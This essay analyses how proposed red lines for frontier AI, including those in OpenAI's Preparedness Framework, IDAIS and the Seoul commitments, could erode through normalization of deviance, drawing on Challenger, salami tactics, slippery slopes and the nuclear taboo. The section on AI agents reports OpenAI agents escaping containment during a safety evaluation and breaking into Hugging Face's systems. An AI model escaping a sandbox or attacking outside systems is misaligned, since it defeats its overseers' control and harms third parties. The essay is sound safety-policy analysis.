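# How Safety Red Lines for Frontier AI Could Erode Through Incremental Normalization

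## What a red line is, and which ones have been proposed for frontier AI

A red line in AI safety is a limit on what an AI system may do, or on what people may do with one, that developers or governments declare and mean to keep whatever the benefits of crossing it. Scientists, companies and campaigners have proposed such limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to arms control, where the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines all rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition rather than management. A red line can fail without anyone abandoning it if people keep its wording but gradually change what they do under it.

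A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether that has happened. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, calls its top level of cyberattack ability Critical. The policy said that OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits, cite that sentence as a red line already in effect. In early August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its coming model, Astra, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model's development, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI described stronger monitoring and security for its research. By 4 September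 it had released Astra. The headline of Fadilpašić's (2026) report, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, continued with "releases it anyway". Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開* (2026), and the company restricted the released version to defensive work, with advanced functions to follow in stages.

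Whether OpenAI crossed its line depends on how one reads its policy. The word "until" makes the halt conditional, and on that reading the company stopped, added safeguards and continued as the policy allowed. On another reading, "halt" meant that OpenAI would not ship a Critical model, yet it shipped one within a month of the warning. The wording favours the first reading, but the dispute remains open because OpenAI both wrote the condition and judged whether it had met it.

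### Norms, taboos and bright lines

A norm is a shared standard of how actors of a certain kind ought to behave, whether or not it is law. For example, armies are expected to spare medical personnel. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink look for norms in the reasons states give for their actions, and they judge a norm's strength separately from whether states obey it. Their example is the United States, which kept landmines in South Korea and went to some trouble to explain why. They argue that it would have had no need to explain if there were no norm against mines. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it. The standard example is the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

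Somebody declares a red line on a particular date, possibly before any norm supports it. For example, in 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop, such as OpenAI's Critical level.

A bright line is a boundary so simple that everyone can see whether someone has crossed it. Publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and alter it, comes close because the file is either on a public server or not. Many proposed AI limits are much less clear. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues say a red line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but concede that several of their own candidates don't meet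 these criteria. "No advising on weapons of mass destruction" is less clear than it sounds, because whether advice is effective depends on what the person asking already knows.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes fixing two boundaries, one where conduct is definitely acceptable and one where it is definitely not, and narrowing the grey area between them case by case. The post contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", which is hard to tell apart from an AI system gathering computing power for a harmless task.

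A simple red line will sometimes forbid harmless things and miss dangerous ones, but it is hard to argue around. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed were divided over red lines for AI systems that do AI research. One participant complained that the more concrete such a line becomes, the less it has to do with the runaway progress people fear. A former researcher at a frontier laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

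### What people do, what systems do, what systems can do

Russell and colleagues, like the Global Call's organisers, sort red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. For surveillance, a limit on use would prohibit a person from using AI to watch a public street, while a limit on behaviour would prohibit an AI agent from spying through a webcam, even when spying would help with a legitimate request. Penalties after the fact may restrain the person, but for the agent, Russell and colleagues would also consider design requirements that apply before deployment.

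That division omits the difference between what a system does and what it can do, which matters a good deal for erosion. The Global Call's organisers list a ban on developing systems *capable* of replicating themselves without authorization under "behaviors", even though a system could have that ability and never use it. It is clearer to separate limits on people (not publishing certain weights), limits on a system's conduct (not copying itself) and limits on its abilities (capability thresholds).

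Someone has to make a decision for a limit on people's actions to be broken, such as when a manager approves a release and an engineer uploads the file. An AI system may break a limit on its own conduct without any human intending it, but the breach still happens at a specific time and may be logged.

Crossing a capability threshold requires neither. Developers train a model to be better at programming in general, and it also gets better at finding security holes, since much of that is the same skill applied to other people's code. They test the model to learn how much of this skill it has, often when most of the training is over, and the answer may be no firmer than OpenAI's "cannot rule out". Nobody has to decide whether to cross the line at any point in this process. Testing during training shortens the delay between crossing the threshold and finding out, but doesn't eliminate it.

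A company can decide what to do after a model reaches a capability threshold. The threshold therefore triggers an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated level. The actual prohibition applies to people, who must not continue without the safeguard. This makes the threshold a poor test for wrongdoing, because nobody is at fault when a model crosses it, and the debate immediately turns to whether the safeguards are good enough, which leaves far more room for judgement.

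### The main proposals

The best-known list of specific red lines comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, which held its second session in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. A project of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, hosted the session with the Beijing Academy of AI (FAR.AI, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five lines and calls the list "non-exhaustive". Its signatories include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao (FAR.AI, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*).

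| Line | Key wording: no AI system should... | What the wording limits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | Ability |
| Power seeking | take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Conduct |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties against biological and chemical weapons | Effect on what people can do; conduct |
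| Cyberattacks | be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses" or equivalent harm | Ability |
| Deception | be "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" whether it might cross the other lines | Ability |

Three of the five red lines limit what a model is able to do. Under a literal reading, a model that could carry out a costly cyberattack unaided has crossed the line even if its developer never uses it, and restricting customers to defensive work does not change that. The other two lines contain the words "unduly" and "substantially", so whether a model has crossed them is open to dispute from the start.

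The scientists also placed the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. They wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and to make access to world markets depend on whether national rules meet a common standard. FAR.AI reported that the Chinese officials who met the group on the second day were enthusiastic, but the proposals were not binding, and the signatories spoke as scientists with no authority over any company.

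Two months later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced, alongside a summit in Seoul, that sixteen organisations had agreed to voluntary commitments. The governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI among the signatories, along with Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

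The companies agreed to have thresholds but did not agree on what the thresholds would be. Home governments might have a say "as appropriate", and each company would go ahead only if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. The signatories also wrote that their approaches "may evolve", provided they published their reasons. Four more companies joined later, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with published policies. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

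The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments, at the United Nations in New York on 22 September 2025. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised it with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In their launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), they reported that more than 200 prominent individuals, including ten Nobel laureates, and 70 organisations had signed. More than 300 individuals have now signed. They include employees of companies that the limits would bind, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer.

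The signatories asked governments for an international agreement on red lines, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, but did not specify the lines. The organisers offer examples, including AI control of nuclear launch, systems that impersonate humans and systems that nobody can switch off. They state, however, that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any of them and that scientists and diplomats must settle the definitions. Leaving the lines open postponed the hardest part of the work, but it was a sensible way to gather signatures, since people who disagree about autonomous weapons can still agree that some limit is necessary.

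This difficulty was evident when 76 experts met in London that December. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, they raised seven areas of unacceptable risk, from chemical and biological threats to the manipulation of children, but did not fully agree on the specific lines they discussed. Participants pointed out that AI systems already help build AI systems, and that any cut-off for self-improvement would therefore look arbitrary.

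More than 1,000 signatories of a separate statement want a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outthinks humans at nearly every task. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence is safe and "strong public buy-in", as reported in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Unlike the Global Call, the statement names both the prohibited act and the conditions for lifting the ban.

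### How far the norm has come

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of an international norm into three stages. In *emergence*, committed advocates try to persuade states to adopt a standard. If enough states do, a *cascade* follows, in which others join because they want legitimacy or the good opinion of their peers. In *internalization*, the standard becomes so ordinary that people stop debating it, as they have stopped debating whether women should vote. Emergence can be very slow. For women's suffrage it lasted from 1848 to 1930, by which time twenty states had given women the vote. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

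Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely tips from emergence into cascade before a third of all states have accepted it. Which states accept it also matters. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. A norm may still cascade if a few critical states stay out, as the United States did from the landmine treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars have no theory of why norms tip, so the one-third mark is only a pattern in past cases.

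By this measure, the AI red lines are still emerging. A third of the UN's 193 members would be about 64 states. In September 2026, the leaders of only 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible oversight body, rather than a list of prohibitions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The same month, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). The United States is arguably the most critical state because so many leading developers are based there.

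Proposed red lines are at different stages of becoming norms. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, though adopting a text takes little effort. Formal acceptance is also wide among companies, but at Seoul they agreed to draw a line without agreeing where. Habit and shame slow the erosion of an established taboo, but most AI red lines so far are declarations, which can erode before a norm has formed around them.

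### Erosion, violation, repeal and revision

A red line erodes when it formally stays in place but people gradually count fewer things as crossing it, or do less when someone does. Each step is too small for anyone to announce as a change of policy.

Unlike gradual erosion, an open violation happens while others still recognise the red line and can object. The norm may survive unharmed, or even grow stronger if the objections are loud enough, and a violator who offers excuses concedes that the violation needed excusing. Repeal is also open, since those who set the limit withdraw it and its supporters know what they have lost and when.

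Justified revision is the hardest to tell from erosion, because both can proceed by small and reasonable-looking amendments. The Seoul signatories' promise to publish reasons helps, but the reasons still have to be of the right kind. New evidence that a danger is smaller than people thought, or a safeguard that has held up under attack, bears on the risk that the line was there to prevent. That a competitor has already gone ahead bears mainly on what it costs to keep the line, and a limit meant to hold whatever the benefits of crossing it cannot give way to that and still be a red line. (There are awkward cases in between, where the competitor's release also reduces the risk that a second release would add.)

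Astra's release fits more than one of these descriptions. If the safeguards met the standard OpenAI had set, the commitment worked as written and there was nothing to revise. If they fell short, the release was a violation, though few outsiders could have shown it at the time. A single release can't establish erosion. The evidence would have to come from whether OpenAI still pauses for later Critical models when a pause has become expensive and the last one ended without a disaster.

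## How small steps cross a limit that no single step would

People find a risk easier to take once they have taken it without harm. The best-documented example involves NASA's space shuttle *Challenger*. A seal failed on 28 January 1986, destroying the shuttle and killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years of decisions behind that launch and found what she called the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a practice that breaks a safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how her 1996 book popularized the idea.

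### From no damage to acceptable damage

Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986), so the original standard allowed no damage to them.

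An early warning came in 1977, when a pressure test showed that the joint bent open under load although it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers did not think the bending would cause significant problems, and the shuttle began flying in 1981 with the same basic joint.

| Launch | What inspectors found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol decided |
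|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First burn on a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Burns on primary rings in two joints | "Not a constraint to future launches" |
| January 1985, at 53°F | Gas past the primary rings; heat on a backup ring for the first time | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring that never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; a burned backup ring | A formal bar on launching, which NASA then waived for each flight |

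The standard changed in 1984. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, which left a margin of about 5 percent. Engineers still had no way to keep the gas off the rings, but they now had a number to compare the damage with, and they counted anything below it as expected.

They also kept relying on the backup ring after they had reason not to. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, because the bending could leave the second ring loose. Yet the chart that went to NASA's top managers in February 1985 listed "redundancy" as one reason the latest damage was acceptable.

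One safety check made the damage more common. Technicians tested the seals by pumping air into the joint, and NASA raised the pressure in stages to make the test more reliable. The air blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas through at ignition. The share of flights with damage in the boosters' nozzle joints rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA knew about the side effect and accepted it.

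The April 1985 damage was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until NASA resolved the problem or showed it would not recur. He then waived it six times in a row. At the hearings, a commissioner suggested that when damage exceeded the expected maximum, Mulloy had simply decided that the shuttle could tolerate more. Mulloy agreed that he had in this case.

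### How the burden of proof reversed

On the evening before the *Challenger* launch, forecasters expected temperatures below freezing. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. One of them, Jerry Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later the company recommended launching.

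Normally the contractor had to show that its rocket was ready. The engineer Roger Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that he and his colleagues instead had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe" that night. Lund testified that they "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work", and that he had not noticed the reversal until days later.

Better evidence was available, but the managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, and saw no pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. Nobody had made this comparison before the launch, and under the usual burden of proof, its absence would have been a reason to wait.

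The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette" in which NASA lowered its standards because it had got away with the last flight. Vaughan disagreed. She wrote that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because the engineers' own analysis had convinced them that it was safe to fly (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Penalties that might deter people from knowingly taking a risk do little when they sincerely believe there is none.

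In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains how competent people could believe this. The warning signals were mixed, since a flight with damage often preceded one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some signals were weak because they came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, such as record cold in Florida. Others became routine, and engineers took the repetition as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. NASA did stop flying when it found an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it came to accept the ambiguous problems.

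### Four mechanisms

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws four recurring mechanisms from the work of Vaughan and others who study disasters.

*Production pressure* discourages caution. NASA needed to keep to its schedule to secure its annual funding from Congress, so it weighed a vague worry about a seal against a definite launch date. Barkett and colleagues find the same pressure behind the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Racing to compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing modified an old aircraft instead of designing a new one. Judging each change acceptable, it added software to correct the handling, then gave that software more authority while letting it depend on a single sensor.

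*False assurance from past success* means taking the absence of disaster as stronger evidence of safety than it is. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch. Even if every flight had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been more than one in three.

Vaughan uses *structural secrecy* to describe how an organization's layers obscure the seriousness of a problem, even when nobody conceals anything. In February 1985, Thiokol and Marshall's 18-page analysis of the O-rings shrank to a single chart on its way to top management and lost its warning about cold weather. The senior managers who approved *Challenger*'s last flight did not know about the launch constraint or the six waivers.

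*Weakened oversight* removes the people who might object. NASA's safety staff depended for money and authority on the organization they were checking, and NASA cut their numbers while flying more often. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency's managers overruled its engineers.

A disaster does not fix these problems for good. After *Challenger*, NASA set up a new safety office but did not give it the direct authority the Commission had recommended. Budget cuts later reduced the safety staff again, and a new run of successful flights made the cuts look reasonable. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*. Foam had been coming loose for years. A few days after the accident, the program's manager said "we were comfortable with it" and still doubted that foam was the cause.

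### Deliberate slices

No one at NASA planned to end up where the agency did, but in politics someone often plans the outcome. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the phrase in its title to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off parts of their own party like slices of salami. The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War, in which an opponent tries to get past a threat by taking steps too small to trigger it.

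*Credible Commitments* gives an example in which the United States has promised to respond to a Soviet invasion. The Soviets send military advisers to East Germany, then bring tank brigades to Berlin for training, and then provoke incidents around West Berlin. They can deny that any of these steps is an invasion. Athenarium quotes Schelling's similar example of a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank and puts his feet in.

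Salami tactics work because retaliation has serious downsides and no single small step seems to justify it. The defender can counter them by announcing in advance which small step will bring a response. This does little against normalization, because the people taking the steps are not testing anyone's resolve and may not realize that their standards have shifted. Salami tactics and normalization can look the same from outside a company.

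### Slippery slopes

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that others will later make decision B, which you oppose. He covers both planned and unplanned slides, and his main example is whether gun registration could lead to confiscation.

One route is for the first step to make the next one easier. Without a gun register, the police would have to search every home to confiscate guns, which would be expensive and would anger even people who own none. With a register, they would know where to look. Some voters who had thought confiscation was not worth the trouble might now support it, without having changed their minds about guns.

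Another is *changed attitudes*. People who get used to registration may start to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who supported a total ban, hoped for a similar effect from banning assault weapons. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes him as writing that the real justification for such a ban was to "desensitize the public". The range of options also affects how extreme a policy looks. A ban on all handguns looks extreme when the alternatives are no ban and a ban on small, cheap ones. Once the narrow ban is law, the options may range from keeping it to banning every firearm, which puts the handgun ban in the middle, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects*.

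Finally, people tolerate small changes. Busy people reasonably ignore a minor rule, and anyone who fights it risks looking like an extremist. A series of changes can therefore pass even if most people would have rejected them had they been proposed together.

A slippery-slope argument is a fallacy when it treats a later step, B, as inevitable, or gives no reason why the first step, A, would make B more likely. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* points out that the first step doesn't logically require the next and only has to make it more likely. The argument can therefore hold even if we can clearly distinguish A from B. Volokh asks whether the people who decide later are likely to draw that distinction. He considers several ways that gun registration could lead to confiscation, and the only ones he finds fairly plausible are those in which registration makes confiscation cheaper or legally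 easier.

Even a sound argument of this kind may not be decisive, because the benefit of A must be weighed against the increase in the probability of B multiplied by the harm B would do. Suppose A is worth 10 units and B would do 500 units of harm. If A raises the chance of B by one percentage point, the expected harm is 5 units and A is still worth having, but if it raises the chance by three points, the expected harm is 15 units and A is a mistake. Refusing every first step also deprives people of the benefits of changes that would not have led to anything worse.

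### A toy model of a moving baseline

A safety check can fail without any dishonesty if people keep resetting its baseline, the standard they compare against, to recent practice. In a toy model with invented numbers, each release of a product adds *s* units of risk, and an alarm sounds when risk exceeds the baseline by more than *d*. After each release, people get used to the new level of risk, and the baseline moves a fraction *a* of the way towards it.

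If the gap at one release is *g*, the gap at the next is (1 − *a*)*g* + *s*, the part the baseline did not close plus the newly added risk. The gap levels off at *s*/*a*, where the baseline closes as much as each release adds. With *s* = 3 and *d* = 5, the alarm behaves as follows.

| Release | Total added risk | Gap if *a* = 0 (fixed baseline) | Gap if *a* = 0.5 | Gap if *a* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
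| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6, alarm | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 5.25, alarm | 3.94 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 5.63 | 3.98 |

With *a* = 0.75, the gap approaches 4 and the alarm never sounds. After 100 releases the risk has risen by 300 units, although a single release that added 6 would have set off the alarm at once. In general, the alarm never sounds if *s*/*a* is at most *d*, which here means *a* is at least 0.6.

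Smaller steps make this worse. If each release adds only 1 unit, the baseline has to close only a fifth of the gap each time to keep the alarm from going off. Frequent minor releases can therefore raise risk further than rare major ones, even when people adjust slowly. Judging a new AI model only by its marginal risk (the risk it adds to what existing models make possible) can move the baseline in the same way.

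The model assumes that someone can measure the risk, which is optimistic for AI. It also does not account for what happened at NASA in 1985, when the alarm sounded but the manager responsible for the boosters had the power to waive it. A fixed baseline helps only if the people under pressure to proceed cannot overrule it.

### Are AI developers drifting?

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are at work in AI companies. Developers compete with each other and the United States competes with China, so people who urge caution have to justify the delay. Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and each generation of models that causes no catastrophe raises the risk that people accept in the next. Safety teams may document a problem but lack the authority to stop a release, and several researchers have resigned in public, complaining that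 products came first. The companies also write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests, which Barkett and colleagues compare with Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX.

AI also lacks an outside standard to drift from. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) contrasts it with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, in line with the ordinary risks of daily life. He held that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now do both. NASA began with a clear rule that no gas should reach the O-rings. When the industry's current practice is the only standard, nobody recognizes a practice as deviant, even if a stricter standard would have ruled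 it out.

This argument is plausible, but it does not show that AI companies are drifting, as Barkett and colleagues admit. All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, so the cases show how normalization works but not how often it leads to an accident. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which suggests that normalization is common but offers little evidence of how often it ends badly. AI failures are also harder to define than a burned O-ring. AI developers discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, although awareness may not help much if the incentives stay the same.

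Barkett and colleagues concede that the evidence, including the resignations and the revised safety policies, also fits organizations that are learning. They propose distinguishing learning from normalization by looking at many policy revisions over time. Revisions that reflect learning should follow new safety information, such as a test result or an accident, while those that reflect normalization should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and make the wording more permissive. Researchers could code the published versions of each policy and compare their dates with the dates of these events.

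The test is good, but it will be hard to run. Leading developers release models so often that almost any revision will come shortly after a rival's launch. A rival's release can also provide real evidence about safety, for instance if the model is widely used and causes less harm than expected. Dates alone won't settle such cases, so researchers would also need to know what evidence the company had when it made the change, and whether it ever tightened a rule when doing so hurt its business.

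### AI agents on the internet

AI agents' internet access shows how a proposed limit can disappear. In earlier discussions of red lines, some people wanted to bar AI systems from acting online by themselves, or to allow it only under intensive human monitoring. Developers now sell agents whose main purpose is to browse websites, run code and complete long tasks online. Some coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, but users can turn the prompts off with a setting, named "yolo" ("you only live once") in one tool.

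Volokh's mechanisms fit this history fairly well. Once a model could read web pages, letting it click on them took little extra work. People who had used an assistant that searched the web would have seen an agent that filled in forms as a modest improvement, and anyone who objected to one more permission would have seemed fussy. The debate moved from whether agents should have access to how companies should monitor that access.

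Accidents have not reversed the trend. In February 2026 Reuters reported that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had exposed more than a million credentials and the email addresses of over 6,000 owners. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be contained during a safety evaluation chained several exploits, escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The second case suggests that a ban on online access would have been harder to keep than its supporters assumed.

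The limit was only a proposal, and developers had not generally committed to it, so it would be too strong to call this the erosion of an established red line. An agent that cannot use the internet is also much less useful, which was a good reason to give up the limit but does not show that the original worry was mistaken.

### Whether ignored lines do harm

Some critics argue that people should stop drawing red lines that nobody will enforce, because each time developers cross one without consequence, everyone learns that the next can be crossed too. After enough of these crossings, people might see even a deadly chemical attack carried out with AI's help as one more broken line rather than the unmistakable reason to act that it should be.

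Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* makes a version of this argument about states. If the United States let the Soviet Union take California and then fought for Texas, he wrote, the Soviets could complain of a broken promise, because the first surrender had told them what to expect. He also thought a vague commitment could be worse than none. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, the United States had made enough claims about East Berlin to be embarrassed, but not enough to feel obliged to use force. It then had to argue that it hadn't lost anything it was entitled to.

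Defenders of red lines reply that past failures don't make the idea useless, just as murders don't make the law against murder pointless. A written limit also makes a breach visible, so critics of a release can ask the developer why it crossed a particular line instead of having to argue about danger in general.

Both sides want enforcement, and they disagree less than they seem to, because the loss of credibility Schelling describes falls on whoever made the commitment. A company that ignores its own published limit gives people a reason to doubt its next one. If it ignores a limit that outside scientists proposed, it breaks no promise, and the scientists lose little beyond some of the attention their next warning might have received.

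## The nuclear taboo: an all-or-nothing boundary

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Nobody declared this limit in advance, the nuclear powers have never signed a general ban on use, and the American government tried to get rid of the limit in the 1950s. It has still held for 81 years, which makes it the best evidence that a prohibition can survive pressure to take a first small step.

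### How an ordinary weapon became a forbidden one

In 1945, officials had to justify doubts about using the atomic bomb, but not support for it. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons". Air raids had already flattened cities in Germany and Japan. After the war, 80 percent of Americans surveyed supported the atomic bombings.

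In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) traced this burden of proof through the American wars against Japan and in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf. She chose wars in which the United States did not need to fear nuclear retaliation, so that deterrence could not explain its leaders' decisions. She found that the burden shifted onto anyone who wanted to use nuclear weapons, whereas at NASA it had shifted onto the engineers who wanted to stop a launch.

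The change had begun by 1950. When President Truman let slip that atomic weapons were under consideration for Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington. A State Department official had warned that month that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". The Joint Chiefs of Staff also had military objections. They had few bombs to spare from the defence of Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that a disappointing strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Yet Truman refused even when only a nuclear weapon would work. The air force had dropped its largest conventional bomb on a dam on the Yalu River and barely scarred it.

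When President Eisenhower took office in 1953, the United States had over a thousand warheads, and he was more willing to use them than his predecessor. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to "break down this false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons, and Eisenhower agreed that the "tabu" would have to go. That May, the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed. A few weeks later, the Chinese accepted terms. Tannenwald admits that non-use in Korea was partly luck, and argues only that the early taboo discouraged a casual strike long enough for other things to happen.

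Eisenhower was still trying to dispel the taboo in 1955, when he said that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) interprets this as an exhortation more than a policy. "Taboos are not easily dispelled by pronouncing them extinct," he said. To dispel this one, Dulles needed a real nuclear explosion that allies would accept, such as a strike on an invasion fleet far from any civilians, but none of the crises of those years provided the opportunity.

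From 1961, by contrast, successive administrations tried to rely less on nuclear weapons and to make the taboo permanent, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (2013), an American defence think tank. They spent heavily on conventional forces in Europe. Soviet officials denied that a war there could stay non-nuclear, but they bought aircraft that would have been useful only in a non-nuclear war. Schelling calls this conventional buildup a form of arms control that neither side acknowledged. It also made restraint easier, since a leader with other ways to fight is less tempted to use nuclear weapons.

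In 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had "loosed the atom against another" for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling was struck by that number, which implied that each year of non-use added to the value of the record and that a single strike would destroy that value.

During the Vietnam War, the aversion to using nuclear weapons extended even to planning. Early in 1968 General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options for the besieged base at Khe Sanh, and Washington shut it down for fear of a leak. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, had already tried to interest State Department planners in a nuclear device that would have only conventional effects on its target. They unanimously opposed it, and still objected when he described a version in which the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States.

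President Nixon had no such qualms. Duck Hook, a 1969 plan, included possible nuclear strikes on North Vietnamese supply routes, and he cancelled it after mass protests against the war. Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have held back if he could have acted in secret.

By the 1991 Gulf War, hardly any senior US officials considered using nuclear weapons, although Iraqi troops massed in the desert made a suitable target. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the defense secretary, "You know we're not going to let that genie loose." President Bush privately decided not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, though his government still hinted to Iraq that it might.

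### Taboo, tradition or self-interest

There are four competing explanations for this record. The *deterrence* explanation is that leaders feared nuclear retaliation. The *military disutility* explanation is that the weapons were of little use in the wars being fought. The political scientist T. V. Paul proposes a *tradition* of non-use. As The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* summarizes it, the effects of these weapons are so horrendous that a state using them would badly damage its reputation, so leaders deter themselves. Tannenwald's *taboo* is stronger, because people who hold it think using the weapons is wrong and may refuse to weigh the option at all.

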